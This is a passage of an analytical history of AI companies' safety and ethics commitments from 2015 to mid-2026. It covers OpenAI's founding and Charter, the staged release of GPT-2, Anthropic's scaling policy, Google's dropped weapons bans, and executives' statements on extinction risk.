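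In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked the American government, and all others, to regulate AI. He wanted a new agency because he thought the technology industry no longer trusted the existing ones. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, they would have to work on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that these rules would prevent anything except accidents. Such appeals were already familiar enough for Dataconomy to run the jaded headline *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015).

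Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Paul Buchheit, who had proposed "Don't be evil" at Google, and especially Dario Amodei.

### OpenAI in private and in public

Less than three months later, Altman was planning to build AI himself. On May 25, 2015, he emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, he would like "someone other than Google" to develop it first. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong collected this email and the founders' other correspondence in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, mostly from exhibits in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

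The private plans included some serious safeguards. In October Altman suggested a safety board to act as a "second key" before anything dangerous was released, according to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In November, in an email that OpenAI itself has published, he proposed bylaws requiring the directors' consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He had also promised to comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it, but in June he advised holding back a planned letter on the subject until the laboratory was running. Perhaps he thought the letter would carry more weight from someone with a laboratory.

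OpenAI (2015) announced itself on December 11 as a nonprofit that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, without any need to make money. The founders wrote that both the possible benefits of human-level AI and the harm it might do "if built or used incorrectly" were hard to grasp. Their warning was much milder than Altman's that spring, and they did not mention extinction. The announcement also did not include a second key or a safety board.

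The drafts show why. Musk wrote that the whole point of the text was "to attract top talent", and Greg Brockman, who became chief technology officer, wanted it to appeal to researchers. Musk also insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not. He eventually gave about $38 million, by the figure in OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). A line in the drafts about low pay became one about difficult work. On the day of the launch, after hearing that DeepMind was about to make his staff large counter-offers, Altman proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He told Musk that the staff felt great anyway, and were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. (Google's new parent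 company had put the same phrase in its code of conduct two months earlier.)

In OpenAI's original announcement, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". That wording appears in the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, and in the passage quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The version now on OpenAI's website ends the phrase at "as possible", and omitting "safely" makes the promise more sweeping than the one the founders made.

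OpenAI's official statements stayed cautious for years. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), the company's blog did not use the word "superintelligence" from 2015 to 2022, although its chief executive had written two essays about the danger of superintelligence before OpenAI was founded.

### Should cautious people build it?

The reasoning in Altman's email of May 2015 also underlies the other two companies, and it has a simple form:

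1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whether or not cautious people take part.
2. How safe it turns out to be depends on who builds it.
3. Therefore cautious people should build it, and should be among the leaders.

The conclusion needs more than the two premises. A new laboratory adds a competitor, and competitors who feel hurried may take less care. Suppose the risk of disaster is *r* if the cautious group stays out. If it joins, it has a chance *q* of getting there first, with a lower risk *c*, but the others, now in more of a hurry, run a risk of *s*. Joining makes the world safer only when

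*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *s* < *r*

As an invented example, let *r* be 20 percent, *c* 10 percent and *q* one quarter. If the extra competition raises the others' risk to 22 percent, the total falls to 19 percent and the cautious group was right to join. If it raises their risk to 25 percent, the total rises to just over 21 percent and joining made things worse. Nobody knows the real values, and people who want to build AI have a motive to guess values that justify doing so. The calculation also holds only if the group stays careful once it is racing.

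OpenAI's emails contain plenty of evidence of a race. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, listed what the company needed to build safe AGI, starting with the best AI results every year and including an eightfold increase in computing hardware. By Altman's account, DeepMind competed hard too. On the day OpenAI launched, he had told Musk that DeepMind seemed to be "planning to go to war" and had been cornering researchers at a conference.

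The founders worried that a careless group might lose control of its AGI, or that a group might keep control of it and rule everybody else. The second worry takes up more of their correspondence. Musk accused DeepMind of a "one-ring-to-rule-them-all" approach. In September 2017, when he wanted control of a planned for-profit arm, Brockman and Sutskever told him that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms would let him become the dictator. In the same email they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement. Within two years of the launch, the founders, who had agreed that the right people should build AGI, could not agree on who those people were. Musk left the board in February 2018.

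OpenAI first proposed to counter the danger of one dominant AI by having many. Altman argued that most people are good and together restrain the occasional Dr. Evil, and that a large number of AIs could likewise restrain a bad one. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked this idea within a week in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined intellectual and financial elites who worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, and so send every household instructions for making one, although a bomb built slightly wrong would blow up half the planet. Sharing protects people against a monopoly but not against accidents. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the essay, Alexander also complained that everyone was discussing who would "use" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave.

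Somebody sent Musk the essay, and on January 2, 2016 Sutskever replied privately. He conceded that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". A researcher who joined because of the name could feel misled by this, though the position was not completely secret. That March, Brockman drafted a similar answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology.

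Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, made a more practical objection in January 2018. He argued that if OpenAI could not afford to compete with Google but kept publishing, Google could copy its advances and use them at far greater scale, so OpenAI might be "making things worse".

### The Charter of 2018

That same day Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety and give governments advice they could trust. He added that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He seems to have both believed in the danger and seen OpenAI's reputation for taking it seriously as an asset. The two are compatible, which is one reason it is hard to judge sincerity from public statements.

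In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To justify building AI, the Charter argues that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge" to deal with AGI's effects, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also predicts that safety and security concerns will lead OpenAI to publish less.

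In answer to the objection about racing, OpenAI wrote that it feared competition late in AGI's development would leave no time for safety precautions. It said it would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

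Few companies have promised, as OpenAI did, to help a rival win. If OpenAI kept the promise at the right moment, there would be one fewer competitor when haste was most dangerous. But the promise had large gaps. OpenAI did not say who would estimate the rival's chances, and it would decide for itself whether the rival shared its values. The promise did not apply if OpenAI was ahead. It also did not cover careless rivals, so OpenAI remained free to race against the people it feared most.

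Later that month, Jack Clark (2018), who worked on policy at OpenAI, testified to the House that much of the company's research was "about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities in specific areas". This frank statement fits the Charter's view that only a leader can make AI safe.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. In a draft of the announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI repeated its promise to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing. OpenAI left this promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). Musk's suit accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission by taking billions from Microsoft and creating the for-profit arm. Jurors decided unanimously in May 2026 that he had sued too late. Axios' *In Musk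 v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) quotes a trial lawyer who thought this did not settle the main question of how far a nonprofit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public.

### Withholding GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI first acted on its plan to publish less when it announced GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of about eight million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent but unreliable prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI released a research paper and a version about a twelfth of that size, but held back the larger models, the training data and the training code.

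OpenAI said it withheld the full GPT-2 model because people could misuse it to write fake news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. Nobody there suggested that GPT-2 might escape human control. The company called the decision an experiment and said it wanted to give researchers time to discuss the implications, though it acknowledged that others could reproduce the work.

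Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at Caltech who also worked at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the work. Journalists had tried the model before most scientists could, and headlines about an AI too dangerous to release gave OpenAI more attention than an ordinary language-modelling paper would have. Supporters answered that researchers were not in the habit of thinking about misuse and needed to start, and that it was better to practise on a model that was probably not very dangerous.

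OpenAI then released the models in stages, in May, August and November. In August two Brown University graduates published their own version of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its largest model on November 5, nearly nine months after the announcement, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell, people rated the credibility of that model's text at 6.91 out of 10 on average, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next size down. Other partners found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the largest model's output, a rate the company considered too low for it to rely on the detector alone.

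These results suggest that the initial warning was exaggerated, at least for this model, but they aren't conclusive, because the largest model had been publicly available for less than three months and careful spammers leave little evidence. The accusation of publicity-seeking is just as hard to prove. The episode did show that one laboratory could gain only a few months by withholding a model.

Withholding models soon became part of OpenAI's business. In June 2020 the company offered GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, as a paid online service. This let OpenAI cut off anyone who misused the model, as the company argued, and also charge for every use.

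### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, a co-author of the papers on both models and by then vice president of research, left OpenAI at the end of 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues, including Clark. They announced it that May with $124 million from investors led by Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind. Anthropic described itself as an AI safety and research company that would build reliable, interpretable and steerable systems. Its launch statement was mild, as OpenAI's had been. In it, Anthropic called large models unpredictable and opaque, and presented both traits as problems for research to solve.

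Amodei gave a fuller explanation in November 2026, with five years of hindsight and an interest in defending his company. He wrote that he had entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medicine, and had then been haunted by the question of whether to work in the field. People around him talked as if building AI were a roll of dice with fixed odds, but he came to think that the odds depended on how people built it. He also came to think that Anthropic could lower the risk from everybody's models as well as its own, through what he calls a "race to the top". Rivals can copy published safety methods, and they have to match good practices to hire the same people. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

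This is the best reply to the objection about racing, because it takes into account Anthropic's effect on other companies. If Anthropic's example lowered their risk from 20 percent to 18, its existence would help even if it never built the most powerful model. Amodei concedes, however, that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, and that leading "also accelerates the field". His evidence that the influence outweighs the acceleration is mostly his own experience of recruiting.

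Anthropic once gave up a commercial opportunity to avoid accelerating the field. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but, it explained the following year, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023, saying that the gap between Claude and publicly available AI systems had narrowed.

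## AI principles after the public backlash, and their retreat, 2016 to mid-2026

From about 2016 the largest technology companies faced the techlash, a public and political backlash over election interference and the misuse of personal data. In *A Vanishing Act*, an essay for the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, Donig writes that from 2016 to 2022 companies responded with prominent commitments to the public good. AI principles were among the most specific of these commitments, but by mid-2026 several companies had weakened or withdrawn theirs.

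### Facebook's new mission

Days after the American presidential election of November 2016, Mark Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that false news on Facebook had influenced the result. Within a year he said he regretted the remark, and Facebook told Congress that posts by a Russian propaganda organisation might have reached 126 million Americans.

In June 2017, between the remark and the apology, Facebook changed its mission from giving people the power to share and "make the world more open and connected" to giving them the power to build community and "bring the world closer together". Zuckerberg said he used to think connecting people would improve the world by itself, but now thought the company had to do more. He still measured success by growth, however, and set a target of a billion people in what he called meaningful communities on Facebook, about ten times as many as at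 the time.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. A researcher's personality quiz had collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it. The data had gone to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's campaign. Zuckerberg apologised in newspaper advertisements and told Congress that Facebook had not taken a broad enough view of its responsibility. In 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to the American consumer protection regulator.

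### Google and Project Maven

At Google, the opposition came from its own staff. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to detect and track objects in drone footage, and Google joined as a subcontractor. The work was worth less than $10 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but people inside Google saw it as a way to win larger defence contracts.

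Some managers expected the work to look bad. In a September 2017 email that the New York Times later published, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, advised colleagues to avoid any mention of AI "at ALL COSTS" when they announced the contract. Google's role became public in March 2018. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Many employees replied that the military could use the same images to choose targets.

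More than 3,100 employees signed a letter that cited "Don't be evil" and asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw Google from the project and promise never to build warfare technology. Some counts reach 4,600 signatures. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens of employees resigned, while the Future of Life Institute's more cautious count was at least a dozen. Google then decided not to renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. Days after confirming this, it published its AI principles, as CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

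### What Google promised in 2018

Google set out seven aims for its AI, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. It called them "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. It then named four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it.
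2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone do so.
3. Technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Technologies whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

These bans were far more definite than "Don't be evil", but each left Google some room for interpretation. The first was a promise to weigh harms against benefits, using Google's own judgment. The third depended on norms that Google did not name, and governments disagree about what is normal in that field. The ban on weapons did not clearly cover Project Maven, because software that sorts drone footage can serve several purposes and Google had always denied that injuring people was the main one. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training,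 recruitment, and search and rescue.

The principles still had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google gave up less than it might seem, because it also lacked some of the security certifications needed to bid for the whole contract, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2021.

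### Eighty-four guidelines and the charge of ethics washing

Many organisations published similar documents. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, researchers in Zurich, reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found that 88 percent had appeared after 2016. Companies had written 19 of them and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. The researchers also found that organisations using the same word often disagreed about what it meant, why it mattered and who had to act on it.

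Critics accused companies of ethics washing, or publishing ethical commitments to look responsible or avoid regulation while changing little about their conduct. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in 2019 after serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He had helped draft a list of uses of AI that Europe should never allow, called "red lines", and said members from industry had insisted on removing that phrase. He believed companies encouraged ethical debate because it delayed laws.

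Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, made a less accusatory argument the same year. He wrote that principles work reasonably well in medicine because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long experience of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licences. AI developers share no such aim and don't need a licence to work. By this argument, a company could be sincere about its principles and still fail to follow them.

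In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise on its AI principles, then closed it nine days later after thousands of employees objected to one of the members. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics research team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper that criticised large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

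Defenders of written principles replied that employees and critics could quote them. When Google staff protested in August 2018 against Dragonfly, the censored search engine planned for China, they pointed out that work on it had continued with the principles in place. They concluded that principles alone were not enough and asked for a say in ethical reviews. In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, by then Google's main AI laboratory, signed a letter arguing that the company's military contracts conflicted with its principles. Google kept the contracts. Even so, a written ban makes it easier for employees to object, because they only have to show that a project is weapons work instead of persuading managers that weapons work is wrong. Donig thinks the later removal of the bans weakened employees' power to press for their values at work.

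### Old and new wording

The table compares what companies wrote at first with what replaced it.

| Document | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles | 2018: no weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | 2025: "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
| OpenAI's usage policy | 2023: no use for "military and warfare" | 2024: no use to "develop or use weapons" |
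| OpenAI's mission, in its tax filings | For 2023: AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | For 2024: to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 2023: a duty to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind | 2026: a decision to proceed may rest partly on a comparison with "relevant competitors" |

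### Google drops its bans

Google was taking military contracts well before it changed its AI principles. In 2021 it and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme. After staff protested against Nimbus in 2024, Google dismissed more than 50 people. Pichai told employees "This is a business" in a memo quoted by Nusca (2025) in *Google’s AI views evolve in an ‘increasingly complex geopolitical landscape’*.

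On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of uses it had ruled out. EFF, an American digital-rights group, counted four lost commitments, but only two disappeared completely. Google still says it will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. Both ideas come from the old list, but Google now takes them into account rather than using them to define what it will not do. Only general language about oversight and due diligence replaces the specific bans on weapons and surveillance. *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (Jersey Evening Post, 2025) sets that language beside the deleted text.

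In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into something billions of people used, and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks that everyone could share. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies with democratic values should work with governments to build AI that "supports national security".

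This is a serious argument for dropping the ban on weapons. Someone who thinks democracies need capable armed forces can reasonably object when the best engineers refuse to help them. EFF objected that when AI misidentifies people as targets, it is little comfort to them that a democracy made the mistake. The argument also does little to explain the removal of the third ban, which covered only surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. A company that wants democracies to lead because they respect human rights should find that ban easy to keep.

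Hassabis had also changed his position. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms of the sale kept DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work. In 2025 he signed the statement explaining why Google no longer ruled out such work.

In the spring of 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, although about 600 employees had signed a letter urging Pichai not to. The contract allows any lawful government purpose, according to a BBC investigation summarised in the Chinese news report *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). The contract excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", so it seems to allow both if someone judges the oversight and control appropriate. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who later resigned from DeepMind, told the BBC that Google appeared to have no power to veto how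 the Pentagon used its AI.

Google describes the revised principles as warmly as it did the old ones. Its February 2026 progress report, quoted in PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise*, calls them "north star standards" and acknowledges that Google updated them the year before (Google, 2026). Hassabis seems to have gone further in private. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher who opposed the Pentagon deal from inside the company, recalls Hassabis insisting that the principles "haven't changed", though this is only Turner's side of the conversation.

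The bans gave reporters and employees a standard to quote each time Google signed a military contract. That was presumably a nuisance, since Google would have had no reason to remove bans that caused it no trouble. Donig therefore goes a little too far in concluding that principles a company can delete overnight "never really were constraints in the first place". But such principles constrain a company only as long as it prefers the nuisance of keeping them to the bad publicity of deleting them.

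### OpenAI's military rules and mission

OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses in January 2024 without announcing the change. It kept a rule against using its tools to develop or use weapons, but this is narrower than the old wording, which also forbade military planning, logistics, translation and intelligence analysis. Early that year OpenAI began helping the Pentagon's research agency with cybersecurity tools. In December it partnered with Anduril, an arms company, to defend American and allied forces against drones, and in June 2025 it signed a $200 million contract for prototypes that covered "warfighting" as well as office work. The Future of Life Institute describes this as a move from prohibition to active embrace within roughly a year.

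At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Critics complained that the terms could allow mass surveillance, and within days OpenAI amended them to say that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Public criticism had put a written limit into a binding contract, which most AI principles have not done. The word "intentionally" leaves unclear whether the limit covers an analyst who collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners.

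The change to the mission in OpenAI's tax filings drew attention because it dropped the word "safely". That omission is weaker evidence of a retreat than it looks, because the later wording matches OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and the company had used it publicly for years. The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" matters more. That phrase dated from OpenAI's founding announcement and had become hard to reconcile with taking billions of dollars from investors.

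OpenAI's broken promise about computing power did more practical damage. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It dissolved the team the following May. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to that share. Comparing old and new texts would not reveal this failure, because OpenAI did not have to change any document to break the promise.

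### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sets conditions for training and releasing models. The first version borrowed from the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. As models became capable of more harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter security and safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would have to stop training more powerful models until it could, whether or not other companies stopped too.

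Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

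The same argument led Anthropic's founders to start the company, and they are now using it against their own safeguard. It may well be correct. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop regardless of them was valuable because keeping it would require sacrifice. If a company withdraws such a promise when that sacrifice becomes more likely, outsiders have a reason to trust its next promise less.

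The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company's own commitments are weaker. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving the protections it already has.

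Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Suppose, for example, that five companies offer models that give criminals much the same help and together create a 5 percent chance of a disaster. Withdrawing any one model would lower the chance only to 4.8 percent, because criminals would switch to another. Each company can then truthfully say that its model adds 0.2 percentage points. If each has set a limit of 1 point, all five can go ahead, although the total risk is five times that limit.

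OpenAI allowed for similar reasoning in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework lets it relax its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models if it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keeps its own protections stronger than theirs.

Anthropic added some checks at the same time. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with the power to appoint directors, must explicitly approve any decision to proceed in which marginal risk plays a major part. Anthropic also promises risk reports every three to six months and an outside review about once a year, which will cover whether it has followed its own procedures but not whether its decisions were safe.

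### The July 2026 assessment

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that Elon Musk helped fund, grades AI companies about twice a year. For its July 2026 report, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted that evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from company documents, news reports and a survey completed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

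Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The reviewers found that these three and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to stop if their models approached certain danger thresholds. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind had written that it might "put on hold further deployment or development" of a model whose safeguards were not ready. The reviewers judged that it had since effectively dropped this commitment. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute noted in its two-page summary that companies were backing away from these promises while publicly calling for a pause.

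Executives who say they would stop if all their main rivals did, but refuse to stop alone, are being consistent. But nobody has agreed to go first, and the institute noted that the companies had not defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

The grades deserve some caution because reviewers relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, which gives a company that writes a great deal an advantage over one that is careful and says little. Anthropic's safety framework received the highest mark, a B-, because it remained more detailed than its competitors', even though Anthropic's retreat drew the sharpest criticism. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat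 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several panel members were already well known for their concern about advanced AI.

This casts little doubt on the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new documents. Some of the commentary is less reliable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That does not match OpenAI's framework, under which the company must first judge that overall risk will not rise. Russell is right that OpenAI makes this judgement about itself, and the reviewers objected that its executives can overrule their own safety advisers.

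Mistral, the French company that came last, complained to Axios that the method penalised open models, which customers can download and adapt with their own safety controls. It said that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else was itself a risk. That is a reasonable defence of open models, but it does not explain why Mistral had published no safety framework more than two years after signing an international commitment to write one. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, took the rising number of survey responses as a sign that companies cared about their grades.

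### A promise kept at a price

Anthropic had worked with American national security agencies since 2024 and held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted a new agreement allowing "any lawful use" of Claude. On February 26, 2026, two days after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, Dario Amodei publicly refused to give up a different promise. He would not accept the agreement unless it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

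In early March the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign organisations and never before applied to an American company. It ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued, alleging illegal retaliation for protected speech. OpenAI had signed its own agreement for classified networks within days of Amodei's refusal. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to Turner, but Google later signed an agreement with the Pentagon too.

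Judged by what companies gave up to keep their principles, Amodei's refusal is the strongest evidence in this period that a company meant what it had written. Anthropic lost a contract and risked losing other customers who depended on the Pentagon. It also gained some admirers, and Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that. The government still needed the company, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, despite the Pentagon's designation.

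Anthropic may have found this promise easier to keep than the promise to pause because refusing one customer, even a very large one, did not stop it from training new models. The promise was also narrow. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current AI too unreliable, so he could change his mind when it improves. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he did not object to Claude helping people choose targets.

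Project Maven continued without Google and grew into the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon runs with the data company Palantir. By 2026 the system included Claude. On February 28, two days after Amodei's refusal, an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and reportedly killed about 120 children. The Washington Post reported that Claude might have played a part in the targeting, which Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

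## Company leaders on extinction and catastrophe, 2023 to mid-2026

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few non-specialists had heard the head of an AI company say that the technology might wipe out humanity. By the end of May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a public statement about that danger. Their companies later weakened their written promises to stop dangerous work, but the three men kept discussing catastrophe in essays, interviews and testimony. Other executives thought the danger was overblown.

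### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large improvement on the model behind the first ChatGPT, on March 14, 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated eight days later, asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

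OpenAI had written in February that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories quoted this and answered, "That point is now."

Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by March 29, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI. The total later passed 30,000. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5.

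A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI most, because its competitors could have kept training until they caught up. Musk had registered a new AI company, X.AI, earlier that month and had no large model to stop training. Stability AI was also well behind in language models. So Musk and the head of Stability AI, the two best-known chief executives on the list, would have lost little from the pause they called for.

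No major laboratory paused. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected any to, because executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

### Altman before the Senate

On May 16, 2023, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 line about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Another witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". CBS News used the second remark in the headline of *Father of ChatGPT* (2023).

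Altman did not mention extinction in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). He said the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks", and wrote more about privacy, children's safety and false information than about future disasters. He nevertheless suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for both the development and the release of models above a certain level of capability, which he did not specify. A regulator with that power could stop a company from training a model, as well as from selling it.

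Altman also called for a new agency and told the senators that the United States should act first but that "we do need something global", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. He had made similar proposals in 2015, before he ran an AI company.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Her approach would spare harmless projects a lot of paperwork. But a company that trained a model able to design a weapon would break no rule until somebody used the model to design one.

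The senators mostly agreed that AI needed regulation but showed no interest in stopping it. Cory Booker, a Democrat, said "There will be no pause" and pointed out that nobody could enforce one.

### One sentence on extinction

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Hassabis and Amodei first among the statement's notable supporters and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

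| Company head | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No | Yes |
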